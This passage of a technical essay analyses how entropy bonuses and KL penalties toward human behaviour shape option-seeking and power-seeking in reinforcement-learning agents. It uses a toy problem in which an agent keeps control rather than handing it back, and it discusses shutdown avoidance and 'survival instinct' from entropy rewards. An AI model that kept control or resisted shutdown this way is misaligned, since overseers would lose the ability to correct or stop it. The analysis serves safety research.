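# Entropy Bonuses and KL Penalties Toward Human Behavior: Their Effects on Option-Seeking and Power-Seeking

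## The two penalties and what it means to seek options

In reinforcement learning, a software agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behavior to earn higher rewards. Designers often add a second term to the reward that depends on how the agent chooses rather than what it achieves. An entropy bonus raises the reward when the agent spreads its choices across the available actions. A KL penalty lowers the reward when the agent's choices depart from a fixed reference policy, which in many applications imitates people. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

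Engineers use the entropy bonus mostly to keep an agent exploring, and the KL penalty mostly to keep it from drifting into behavior that scores well but makes no sense. Each term can also change which situations are worth reaching, so both are relevant to the long-standing worry that capable agents will keep their options open, resist shutdown and gain control over their surroundings, almost regardless of their goals.

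### Policies, entropy and divergence

A state is the situation an agent is in, and an action is one of the choices it can make there. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, r, and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

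Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. When the agent can observe the whole state, some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state) is optimal, as Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017). A designer who wants the agent to spread its choices across several actions has to write that into the objective.

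Entropy measures the spread:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The sum runs over the available actions, and the logarithm is natural. With two actions, entropy is highest for an even split, at log 2, or 0.693. A 95–5 split has entropy 0.199, and a policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. With n actions the maximum is log n, which is 2.08 for eight actions and 0 for one. However, Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy can be random at every step and still stay within a small region of the states it could have visited.

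KL divergence compares the agent's policy with a reference policy, π₀:

KL(π || π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The divergence is zero when the agent and the reference agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference takes the first of two actions 95% of the time and the second 5%. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.05), or 0.830, for an agent that splits evenly. It is only 0.051 for an agent that always takes the first action, and log 20, or about 3.00, for one that always takes the second. The penalty is therefore largest when the agent favors actions the reference rarely takes, and it is infinite if the agent ever takes an action the reference never takes.

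The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.495 instead of 0.830. Penalties in reinforcement learning usually put the agent's policy first, as above. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a study of driving agents, combines an entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a policy cloned from human driving, but it puts the human policy first. That order penalizes an agent mainly for neglecting things people do, and much less for adding things they rarely do.

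### The two objectives

With an entropy bonus, the agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ r + α H(π) ]

and with a KL penalty, the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ r − β KL(π || π₀) ]

where the sum runs over time steps t, and the entropy or divergence is that of the action probabilities in the state the agent has reached. The coefficients α and β set the exchange rate between the extra term and the reward. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, whose algorithm made the first objective a standard tool in robotics and control, call α the temperature. As it goes to zero, ordinary reward maximization returns. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the temperature.

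The two objectives are closer than they look. Let the reference be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the |A| available actions probability 1/|A|. Then

KL(π || uniform) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) · |A| )
= Σ π(a) log π(a) + log|A|
= log|A| − H(π)

The second line uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying by −β turns the penalty into β H(π) − β log|A|, which is an entropy bonus minus a constant. For the 95–5 policy, the identity gives 0.693 − 0.199, or 0.495 if the terms aren't rounded first, which matches the swapped calculation above. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses the identity to treat the entropy bonus as a special case of the KL penalty. An entropy bonus therefore pulls the policy toward a particular behavior, choosing uniformly at random.

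The usual claim that the two agree "up to a constant" holds only if every state offers the same number of actions, because they differ by α log|A|. When the number varies, an entropy bonus can add up to α log|A| to the reward in a state, so its maximum is higher in states with more actions. A KL penalty toward the uniform distribution over the actions available in each state (the normalized uniform penalty) adds at most zero in any state. Episode length also matters because the difference accrues at each step, so an agent that can lengthen or shorten an episode can change the total.

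*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019), which compares the two objectives, finds uniform behavior hard to justify as an anchor when the action space is large. A language model that picked uniformly from its vocabulary, for example, would produce gibberish. A non-uniform reference is more informative, but it changes how the penalty affects exploration. According to *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), the penalty then discourages exploration where the reference puts nearly all its probability on one action and encourages it where the probability is spread out.

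### Soft value

To see what either term does to an agent that looks ahead, one needs the value of a state with the term included. This is the soft value: the most that the agent can expect from a state when the entropy or KL term counts along with the reward. Let Q(a) be the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted soft value of whatever follows it. For the KL penalty the soft value is

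V = β log Σ π₀(a) exp( Q(a)/β )

and the policy that attains it is π(a) = π₀(a) exp( (Q(a) − V)/β ). Schulman and colleagues prove this by rearrangement. For any policy at all, expected Q minus the penalty equals V minus β times that policy's divergence from the one just given. Since a divergence is never negative, no policy can beat V, and only the given policy reaches it. For the entropy bonus the formula is the same with α in place of β and without the π₀(a) weights: V = α log Σ exp( Q(a)/α ).

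The two penalties differ only in how they weight the actions. With the same 95–5 reference and β = 1, suppose the rarer action is worth 1 more than the common one. The best policy under the KL penalty raises the rarer action's probability from 5% to about 12.5%. Under an entropy bonus with α = 1, which weights both actions equally, the same advantage gives that action a probability of 73%.

All this assumes that the extra term is part of the return, which isn't always the case. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues distinguish their objective from methods that raise entropy only at the current step and don't try to reach states where entropy will be high later. Galashov and colleagues add that many implementations use entropy only as an auxiliary loss. Such a loss makes the agent's present choices more random but gives it no direct incentive to steer toward one future over another. So whether a finding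 about "entropy regularization" concerns an incentive to seek options depends on where the programmer put the term.

### Penalties anchored to people

The most familiar KL penalty is the one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgments of a language model's answers, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model is only an approximation, a language model trained hard enough against it may produce repeated text, mixed languages or confident nonsense. The penalty is meant to limit this. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty toward a reference model. In practice, the software samples text from the model in training and compares the log-probabilities that this model and the reference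 model assign to it.

A human-imitation policy, one trained to predict what people would do or write, is an idealization of the references that developers actually use. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the reference as purely predictive, a model of what a trusted source would write next. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes it as usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and Lambert says that this is most often an instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Some references have therefore already been optimized for something other than prediction. Game-playing research offers a cleaner example of a human reference. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applies the penalty toward a policy learned from human play while the program searches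 for a move, to predict human moves better.

Quantilizers are another way to anchor an agent to human behavior. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as an alternative to agents that take the best available plan. A quantilizer ranks the plans in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how likely the reference was to choose each. Carey (2019) explains in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that at q = 1 the agent imitates the reference, and as q approaches 0 it takes the best plan that the reference would ever take. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. If people would choose some disastrous plan once in a thousand tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most once in a hundred. MIRI's *New paper* (2015)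 gives the corresponding limit on expected cost, which at q = 0.1 is ten times the reference's. A KL penalty sets no such limit on individual plans. It penalizes the average log-ratio between the agent's probabilities and the reference's, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a large departure.

### Options and power

Option-seeking means preferring a state because more futures, or more useful ones, can follow from it. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and avoiding shutdown is one way to do so. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make this second idea exact. They imagine drawing a reward function R at random, work out the best return V(s) obtainable from a state s under it, and average over the draws:

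POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control, and the factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in the better of two outcomes has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With eight such outcomes, the state's power is 8/9. Under this definition, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

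More options usually mean more power, but entropy is measured over actions, while power depends on what the actions lead to. Eight buttons that all open the same door allow as much entropy as eight that open different doors, but they give no more power than a single button would.

A preference for options can come from the reward or from an entropy bonus. Turner and colleagues' theory describes the first case. Their agents receive no bonus for variety, but open options are useful for most of the goals an agent might have. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that have no reward for any outcome and maximize the entropy of their future paths. This is the entropy-bonus objective with every reward set to zero, so the bonus creates the whole preference. The agents eat only because food allows further movement, and those that can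 store a lot of food ignore it most of the time. We can therefore tell the two origins apart by removing the reward and checking whether any preference for options remains.

### The handover example

We can compare the rules on the same numbers using a small decision problem. An agent controls some process, and people would like control back. The agent first chooses whether to hand control back, which leads to a single continuation, or keep it and then choose among eight continuations. In one version, all rewards are zero. In the other, one of the eight continuations has a reward of 3 and all other rewards are zero.

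The human-imitation policy hands control back 95% of the time. When it keeps control, it picks the rewarded continuation 10% of the time and splits the other 90% evenly among the remaining seven. Its probabilities are the same in both versions. There is no discounting, the bonus or penalty applies at both steps, and α and β equal 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Plan | Probability under the human-imitation policy | Reward, first version | Reward, second version |
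|---|---|---|---|
| Hand control back | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep control, take the paying continuation | 0.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Keep control, take one of the other seven | 4.5% in total | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are invented, and real agents face longer problems in which nobody can list the continuations. But if each continuation is a lasting outcome, keeping control scores 8/9 on Turner and colleagues' measure of power and the alternative scores 1/2, so keeping control is the power-seeking action whatever the agent's reward is.

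The table also illustrates the disagreement about human-anchored penalties. Cohen and colleagues argue that with such a penalty, very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference should stay very unlikely. MIRI makes a similar case for quantilizers, which should be less likely to seize resources if such plans are bizarre under the reference distribution. People do mostly hand control back, but not always, and few would call it bizarre to seek money, promotion, allies or a say in decisions. Anchoring an agent to human behavior may give it less reason to seek power, or it may leave that reason intact and penalize only the methods people rarely use, which would move its power-seeking toward the routes people do use.

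## The case that an entropy bonus rewards keeping options open

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading its choices across actions, which it can do only where it has several. If the bonus counts toward the return, the agent gains by steering toward states that will offer more choices later, even if none of those choices brings any other reward. We can calculate this gain exactly in small problems, and the calculation also shows that the bonus doesn't always count what people mean by options.

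### From soft value to the number of paths

With an entropy bonus, the soft value of a state is

V = α log Σ exp( Q(a)/α )

and the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp( Q(a)/α ). Every extra action is therefore worth something. If a state has soft value V and the designer adds an action worth Q′, the soft value rises by α log(1 + exp((Q′ − V)/α)), which is positive however poor the new action is. A second copy of a state's only action adds α log 2, or 0.69α. An action worth 3α less than the state's soft value adds about 0.05α. An agent that cares only about reward would gain nothing from either, since neither improves on its best choice.

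To see how this adds up over time, suppose that all rewards are zero, that each action leads to one definite next state, that there is no discounting, and that every path ends after a finite number of steps. In problems of this kind, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) sets out, an action's value is its reward plus the soft value of the next state. Let N(s) be the number of different action sequences that lead from state s to an end. At an end state there is nothing left to choose, so N is 1 and the soft value is 0, which equals α log 1. One step earlier, an action that leads to state s′ is worth α log N(s′), so

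V(s) = α log Σ exp( log N(s′) ) = α log Σ N(s′) = α log N(s)

Applying the same step to each earlier state shows that, without reward, the soft value of a state is α times the logarithm of the number of paths available from it.

The agent takes each action with probability N(s′)/N(s), so it is more likely to take actions that lead to more futures. Multiplying these fractions along a path gives the same probability for every complete path, so the agent chooses evenly among whole futures rather than among its immediate actions. When there are rewards, each path is weighted in the count by exp(R/α), where R is its total reward.

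*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), which develops a method for sampling objects in proportion to a score, criticizes entropy-regularized learning for favoring end states that many paths lead to. With a suitable temperature, the chance of finishing in a given end state is proportional to the state's score times the number of paths that lead there. Longer sequences typically have exponentially more paths, so the agent visits their end states far more often than their scores warrant. In an agent acting in the world, this bias is the simplest form of the incentive to seek options.

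When an action has several possible results, the agent is risk-averse about the number of paths it keeps open. This is because it averages the results' soft values, which are logarithms of path counts. An action with equal chances of leading to eight paths or one is therefore worth as much as √8, or about 2.8, guaranteed paths, although the average count is 4.5.

### The handover example under an entropy bonus

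In the first version of the handover example, where all rewards are zero, handing control back leaves one path and keeping it leaves eight. The agent takes each of the nine paths with equal probability, so it keeps control with probability 8/9. Keeping control also scores 8/9 on Turner and colleagues' measure of power, but the two values match only because both quantities happen to have the form n/(n + 1).

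In the second version, with α at 1, the rewarded continuation counts as exp(3) paths, or 20.1, and the other seven count as one each. That makes 27.1 paths with control and 1 without it, so the agent keeps control with probability 27.1/28.1, or 0.964. It takes the rewarded continuation 71.5% of the time and hands control back 3.6% of the time.

Without the bonus, the agent would be indifferent in the first version and would always keep control in the second. The bonus therefore creates the agent's entire preference in the first version. In the second, it makes the agent hand control back slightly more often, because it also rewards variety at the first step. We can separate the two effects by calculating how large a reward people would have to give for a handover for the agent to choose it half the time.

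| α | Chance of keeping control, first version | Chance of keeping control, second version | Reward needed for even odds, first version | Reward needed for even odds, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.998 | 1.04 | 3.01 |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.964 | 2.08 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.907 | 6.24 | 6.82 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 20.79 | 21.22 |

In the second version, a larger bonus makes the agent hand control back more often, up to one time in nine, but it also increases the incentive needed for a reliable handover without limit. Measuring only how often the agent gives up control would therefore make the bonus look helpful. In the first version, the size of the bonus, α, changes the incentive needed but doesn't affect the agent's choices when no other rewards are involved.

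### Allowed actions and distinct outcomes

The count includes every action the designer has listed, whether or not the actions lead to different results. If all eight continuations had the same effect on the world, the agent would still keep control eight times in nine. If the designer replaced the single hand-back button with eight identical ones, each side would have eight paths, and the agent would keep control only half the time.

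Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. An agent that maximizes action entropy takes each action a third of the time, so it reaches that state two-thirds of the time. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead. When each action's result is certain, this means replacing the usual bonus for an action, −log π(a), with minus the logarithm of the total probability of all actions that have the same result, so duplicates count only once. In the handover example, the agent would choose with even odds if all eight continuations had the same effect, and the probability would return to 8/9 if their effects all differed. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*,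 also allow, as an alternative, a bonus for visiting states that the agent rarely visits in the long run.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the effect of duplicate buttons also occurs wherever an agent's actions have stopped mattering. In their example, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its next number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it receives −1 whatever it does.

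For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in the entropy formula, and a uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w. In the bad state, the agent can spread its choices over the full width of 2, for a bonus of 0.69 at α = 1, which cancels most of the loss. In the good state, it must stay within a width of 0.2, where the entropy is −1.61. Ignoring the discount factor of 0.99, the soft values are about −0.31 for the bad state and −0.61 for the good one, so the agent prefers the bad state. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which counts entropy in the return, settled on actions that lead to the bad state. PPO, a widely used algorithm that Zhang and colleagues chose to represent methods that don't count entropy in the return, learned to go to the good state.

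The example shows that the option-seeking an entropy bonus produces need not lead to power. An agent in the bad state can take any action, but none of them achieves anything. Acting at random loses a lot of reward where one action is much better than the others, but loses none in a hopeless position, so the bonus favors positions where the agent's choices make little difference. Zhang and colleagues prove that this effect can be arbitrarily large. For any decision problem with continuous actions, and any state in it, one can insert intermediate states that leave the reward-maximizing policy unchanged but make the entropy-regularized agent follow any chosen distribution at that state.

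Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic control tasks. In one, a simulated vehicle traveling at high speed was about to leave its path. SAC steered it further off, because the policy had high entropy in the states off the path, while PPO braked and steered back. Changing SAC to use ordinary values wherever these differed sharply from the soft ones mostly corrected the error. So the link between entropy and useful options depends on whether the actions available in a state still lead to different places.

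### Filling path space as a goal

Some researchers treat the preference for open futures as a theory of behavior. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose the maximum occupancy principle, which holds that an agent's goal is to fill as much of the space of future paths as possible, and that food, safety and other rewarding things matter only as means to that goal. The paper is the published version of the 2022 work on agents that eat only to keep moving. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes the principle as inverting the usual view that curiosity evolved to serve reward.

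The agent's return is

−Σ γᵗ log( π(a)^α · P(s′)^β )

where P(s′) is the probability of the next state given the action. On average, this pays α times the entropy of the agent's actions plus β times the entropy of what the world does in response. With β at zero, only the ordinary entropy bonus remains. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few conditions. The gain from a step has to depend smoothly on its probability and be larger for less likely steps, and the occupancy of a path has to be the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

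Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as a state that the agent can never leave and where its only action is "stay". Under any policy, this state has zero entropy at every step and therefore zero value. Agents avoid it for that reason alone, and the paper describes this as a built-in "survival instinct".

In one experiment, the agent is a mouse in a grid world with a cat, an obstacle, a single source of food and a home the cat can't enter. The mouse has nine moves, loses energy at every step and dies if it starves or the cat reaches it. With α at 1 and β at 0, the mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle and then ate while the food was unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked being caught when it had little. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a second mouse that earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive and took enough random actions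 to have a similar lifespan. The second mouse spent more time near the food and circled the obstacle clockwise about 90% of the time, while the first circled in each direction almost equally often.

Both mice looked after themselves, but only the second was rewarded for it. The first protected its life and its food supply because both kept later moves available. Under Turner and colleagues' theory, we would expect the same pattern from most reward functions. But the first mouse had no goal beyond having moves to make, and it survived in many different ways, whereas a reward maximizer needs only one.

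The mouse's problem is small enough to solve exactly, but the incentive also appears with a standard learning algorithm. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot with all rewards set to zero, ending each run if the robot's torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay up, walk and sometimes jump. When they added an energy level and a distant food source, it went directly to the food before wandering again.

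A further experiment tests when an agent keeps options open for another creature. The agent can open or close a fence by pressing a lever, and a pet wanders at random but can cross only when the fence is open. With β at zero, as with an ordinary entropy bonus, the agent left the fence open only about half the time, because pressing the lever was just another action it could take. The pet spent most of its time confined to one side. With β at 1, the pet's wandering added to the agent's return, and the agent left the fence open almost all the time.

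Rewarding the world's randomness has its own drawback, because noise then counts as choice. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives the example of an agent with both weights at 1 that can either read an unknown bit or trigger a coin flip, and has no more choices after that. In any given world, the agent counts one path for reading, which has one possible result, and two for the coin flip, which has two. It therefore reads the bit only a third of the time.

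### Keeping clear of constraints

Most designers add the bonus to a task reward, and the question is then how much reward the agent will give up for later choices. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study this in problems with failure states that the agent should never enter. They call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it. A policy that takes only viable actions can have an entropy of at most

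ln( number of viable actions in the state )

An agent with four viable actions can get an entropy bonus of up to 1.39α per step, and one with three can get up to 1.10α. States close to failure usually have fewer viable actions, so the agent tends to get a smaller bonus there.

Massiani and colleagues' clearest test is a grid world they call the fenced cliff. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff, and the right-hand column is the target. Each step outside the target carries a penalty of 1. A fence removes any move that would lead into the cliff, so the agent has three moves on squares next to the cliff and four on the others. As they raised the temperature, the agent's most likely path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the target.

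The fence rules out the simpler explanation that the agent avoids the cliff because its partly random actions might take it over the edge. Since it can't fall, the only drawback of the edge is the missing move. Squares two steps from the cliff also lose some value because one of their moves leads to a square with fewer moves, and the effect continues across the grid.

With the reward removed, the agent's preference depends on where it starts. From the left, its most likely path leads to the top-left corner, away from the edge. From the right, it heads for the target, where it still receives the full entropy bonus of 1.39α per step even though none of the four moves changes its position. So the agent will avoid a cliff to keep one more move available, but it will also enter a trap where its moves have no effect.

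Massiani and colleagues also prove that raising the temperature α never makes the best policy give up entropy in exchange for reward. Suppose one agent is optimal at a low temperature and another at a high one. Each does at least as well as the other on its own objective, and combining the two inequalities shows that the second agent has at least as much total discounted entropy as the first.

Massiani and colleagues then tested trained agents on two simulated systems. The first was a pendulum that starts upright and receives more reward the closer it gets to a 40° lean, which its motor is too weak to hold. Leaning more than 90° counts as failure. Policies trained at higher temperatures settled closer to upright and coped better with disturbances. To test this, they added random noise of up to 1.0 to each policy's most likely action, on a motor with a range of −2 to 2. Policies trained at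 a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, compared with nearly all episodes for those trained at 0.5.

The second was a one-legged hopper that earns reward for moving forward and staying healthy. With noise of up to 0.5 on a range of −1 to 1, it avoided failure in 31% of episodes when trained at a temperature of 0.1 and in 92% when trained at 0.8. Results varied a lot between training runs, however. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to hop slowly, and others learned to stand still and collect only the reward for staying healthy.

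The pendulum and hopper results are weaker evidence of option-seeking than the fenced cliff. Both the pendulum and the hopper can fall, their policies acted randomly during training, and failure ended the episode, so ordinary caution would push them toward the same behavior. If the standing hopper is an example of option-seeking, it is a very modest one, because it keeps its choices open by avoiding risk, without acquiring anything.

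### Staying alive to collect the bonus

An agent can also collect more entropy by making the episode last longer. The bonus raises the reward at every step before an episode ends and adds nothing afterward, so it changes how attractive ending the episode is. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) seems to be the first paper to isolate this effect in a standard algorithm. It calls the effect reward inflation and says that practitioners had largely ignored it.

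They demonstrate it on a task called SimpleChain, a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left, each step has a reward of −0.05, and the episode ends only when the agent reaches the right-hand end, where the reward is 0. The agent's action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upward move it to the right. Choosing evenly over the full range has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.7. With α fixed at 0.2, the bonus is about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains about 0.09 per step after the step penalty. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yu and colleagues used, staying in the chain forever gives a total return of about 9, which is more than the agent gets by reaching the end.

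SAC accordingly made almost no progress. Yu and colleagues also tried the common version of SAC that adjusts α during training. This version eventually learned to finish every time, but more slowly, because the incentive to stay lasts until the bonus drops below 0.05.

The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged walker, which earns a total of 300 points for reaching a distant point and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million steps of training, SAC's walker began doing the splits, which kept it from falling but also from moving forward. Most of its episodes ran to the limit of 1,600 steps while it collected the entropy bonus. By two million steps the bonus was very small, but the walker was still struggling to unlearn the habit. An incentive present only early in training can therefore continue to affect behavior after the incentive is gone.

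Yu and colleagues propose two remedies with different effects on option-seeking. The first, SACLite, uses entropy when updating the policy but leaves it out of the value estimates, so the agent has no reason to seek states where it could act randomly. In the handover example at α = 1, this reduces the probability of keeping control from 0.889 to 0.5 when all rewards are zero. When one continuation has a reward of 3, the probability falls only from 0.964 to 0.902, because most of the incentive to keep control then comes from the reward.

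The second remedy, SACZero, keeps entropy in the value estimates but subtracts its running average at each step, so a step with average entropy adds nothing. This removes the gain from making episodes longer, and SACZero learned to finish SimpleChain. But states with more entropy than average still get higher value estimates. Both plans in the handover example last two steps, so subtracting the same amount from each step leaves the difference between the plans unchanged, and the agent would still keep control eight times in nine.

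On a wide range of simulated robot tasks, SACLite performed about as well as SAC or better. It also did better on some tasks that can't end early, so the bonus must distort the objective in other ways besides the survival effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing size of the bonus makes values harder to learn, and that the bonus may distract the agent from its task. When they added an obstacle to a small navigation test after training, SACLite scored 9.68 and SAC scored 9.46.

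This need not conflict with Massiani and colleagues' recommendation to keep the temperature up for robustness, because the two groups measured different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether the agent still earns a high return when the environment or the reward changes, and found that randomness in the policy was enough. Massiani and colleagues tested whether the agent avoids failure when noise disturbs its actions. Their explanation depends on including entropy in the value, which makes the agent keep its distance from failure in advance. Using SACLite to remove option-seeking may therefore reduce that distance.

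### What the agent can do after it stops

Yu and colleagues also tried a version of SimpleChain in which reaching the right-hand end doesn't finish the episode, so the agent can stay there and keep collecting entropy. All three algorithms then learned the task equally well. If every state allows the same entropy, including the states that come after success, failure or shutdown, the bonus adds the same amount to each, and the preference for staying active disappears.

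In the handover example, suppose handing control back leads to a state with eight actions that do nothing. The agent then keeps control half the time when all rewards are zero, and 77% of the time when one continuation has a reward of 3. The remaining preference for keeping control in the second case is due to the reward.

The entropy bonus makes a larger difference in long problems. For example, an agent might always have four actions while it is running but only a single action forever after shutdown. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus makes running worth α log 4 / (1 − 0.99), or about 139α, and shutdown worth 0. The difference disappears if the designer gives the off state four actions that do nothing, and with eight such actions the agent prefers to be off.

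Theorists usually give an agent only one action after it shuts down. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many decision problems represent shutdown as one state that leads only to itself, so only a very particular reward function makes an agent shut down. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the maximum occupancy principle to agents that can't observe everything, gives every state without energy a value of zero because no further paths are possible from it. Assuming that no options remain is reasonable for a dead animal, but for a machine it is a modeling choice, and the agent's apparent will to live depends on it.

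In the unfenced version of Massiani and colleagues' cliff, the entropy bonus continues after failure, which can make the agent unsafe. An agent that falls receives a fixed penalty and is trapped for good, but it still receives the bonus for randomizing among four moves that do nothing. For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature made the penalty too small to keep the agent safe. In the pendulum and hopper experiments, failure ended the episode and stopped the bonus, which Massiani and colleagues say works like an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. Stopping the bonus at failure makes an agent more careful, but if the bonus also stops at shutdown, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off.

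With continuous actions, the entropy bonus can become a penalty. A uniform distribution over an interval narrower than 1 has negative entropy, so the agent is penalized at every step, and Yu and colleagues note that it may then end the episode too early. The bonus can change sign within a single training run. For the walker, the program adjusted α to bring entropy toward a target of about −1.6 per action dimension, so a bonus that first rewarded the walker for continuing would become a small penalty once the policy reached that target. Entropy also depends on the units of the action. Expressing the same motor command in thousandths of the original unit raises its entropy by log 1,000, or 6.9, per dimension.

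Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that replacing the entropy bonus with the normalized uniform penalty removes the advantage of merely having more actions. With the bonus and no other reward, a designer can make the same machine resist, ignore or seek shutdown by changing how many actions the program lists for the off state.

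## The case that a penalty toward human behavior reduces option-seeking

The argument that a penalty toward human behavior reduces option-seeking is based on how a KL penalty differs from an entropy bonus. With an entropy bonus, an agent can get more reward by reaching states that offer more choices. A KL penalty can only reduce reward, and the agent can avoid it by choosing as the reference would, which is as easy in a state with one action as in a state with eight.

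### From soft value to the reference's returns

As in the path count for the entropy bonus, suppose that each action leads to one definite next state, without discounting and with finite paths, so that an action's value Q(a) is its reward r plus the soft value of the next state, s′. Putting this into the soft value for the KL penalty, V = β log Σ π₀(a) exp( Q(a)/β ), and removing the logarithm gives

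exp( V(s)/β ) = Σ π₀(a) exp( r/β ) exp( V(s′)/β )

The right-hand side is an average over the reference's next action. The same equation holds for V(s′), so we can substitute it again and again until the path ends, where the soft value is 0. The rewards add up inside the exponential, and the result is

V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp( R/β ) ]

where R is the total reward on the rest of the path and E_ref is the average over paths that the reference would take from s. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use this formula to train a model that steers a language model without changing its weights. They need to learn only how the reference's rewards are distributed, because a state's soft value depends on nothing else.

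The best policy takes each action with probability π₀(a) exp( (r + V(s′) − V(s))/β ). When we multiply these along a path, the intermediate values cancel:

P(path) = P₀(path) exp( R/β ) / E_ref[ exp( R/β ) ]

Here P₀(path) is the path's probability under the reference. The agent reweights the reference's paths by the exponential of their return, so two paths with the same return keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference. Suppose people complete a task honestly 19.9% of the time, complete it by seizing someone else's resources 0.1% of the time, and otherwise fail. If both kinds of success earn the same reward, the trained agent will succeed more often, but still honestly 199 times for every time it seizes resources.

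The formula also holds for the objective as a whole. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that, without discounting, the per-step penalties add up to the divergence between the agent's and the reference's distributions over complete texts. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the objective then equals the reference's soft value minus β times the agent's divergence from the reweighted distribution. Training can't change the reference's soft value, so it can raise the objective only by moving the agent toward the reweighted distribution.

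The formula can overstate value when the assumption of definite next states fails. Suppose that a coin flip, which the agent can't influence, gives a reward of 3 for heads and 0 for tails. Its expected reward is 1.5, but the formula at β = 1 would give 2.36, as if the agent could make heads more likely by accepting a penalty. Zhou and colleagues point out that text generation satisfies the assumption, because choosing a token simply adds it to the text. An agent that searches the web or negotiates with a person doesn't satisfy it. For such an agent, the step-by-step equations still hold if V(s′) is averaged over the possible next states, but they no longer reduce to a single average over paths. Discounting also prevents this reduction.

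### Survival and extra options without reward

If all rewards are zero, exp(R/β) is 1 on every path, so every state has value β log 1 = 0. This result also holds with random transitions and discounting, because the KL penalty is zero when an agent copies the reference policy and positive when it deviates. Copying the reference is therefore the best policy from every state, and its value is 0.

Under a KL penalty, being switched off is then worth exactly as much as running, no matter how many actions the program lists for the off state. With an entropy bonus, that number determined whether running was worth more or less than shutdown. The mouse that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained on entropy alone learned to lure the cat away from the food. If it had been trained with a penalty toward the uniform distribution instead, it would move at random until it starved or the cat caught it.

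The same holds for single options. Suppose a state has soft value V, and a new action worth Q′ becomes available, which the reference takes with probability p, reducing its other actions in proportion. The new soft value is

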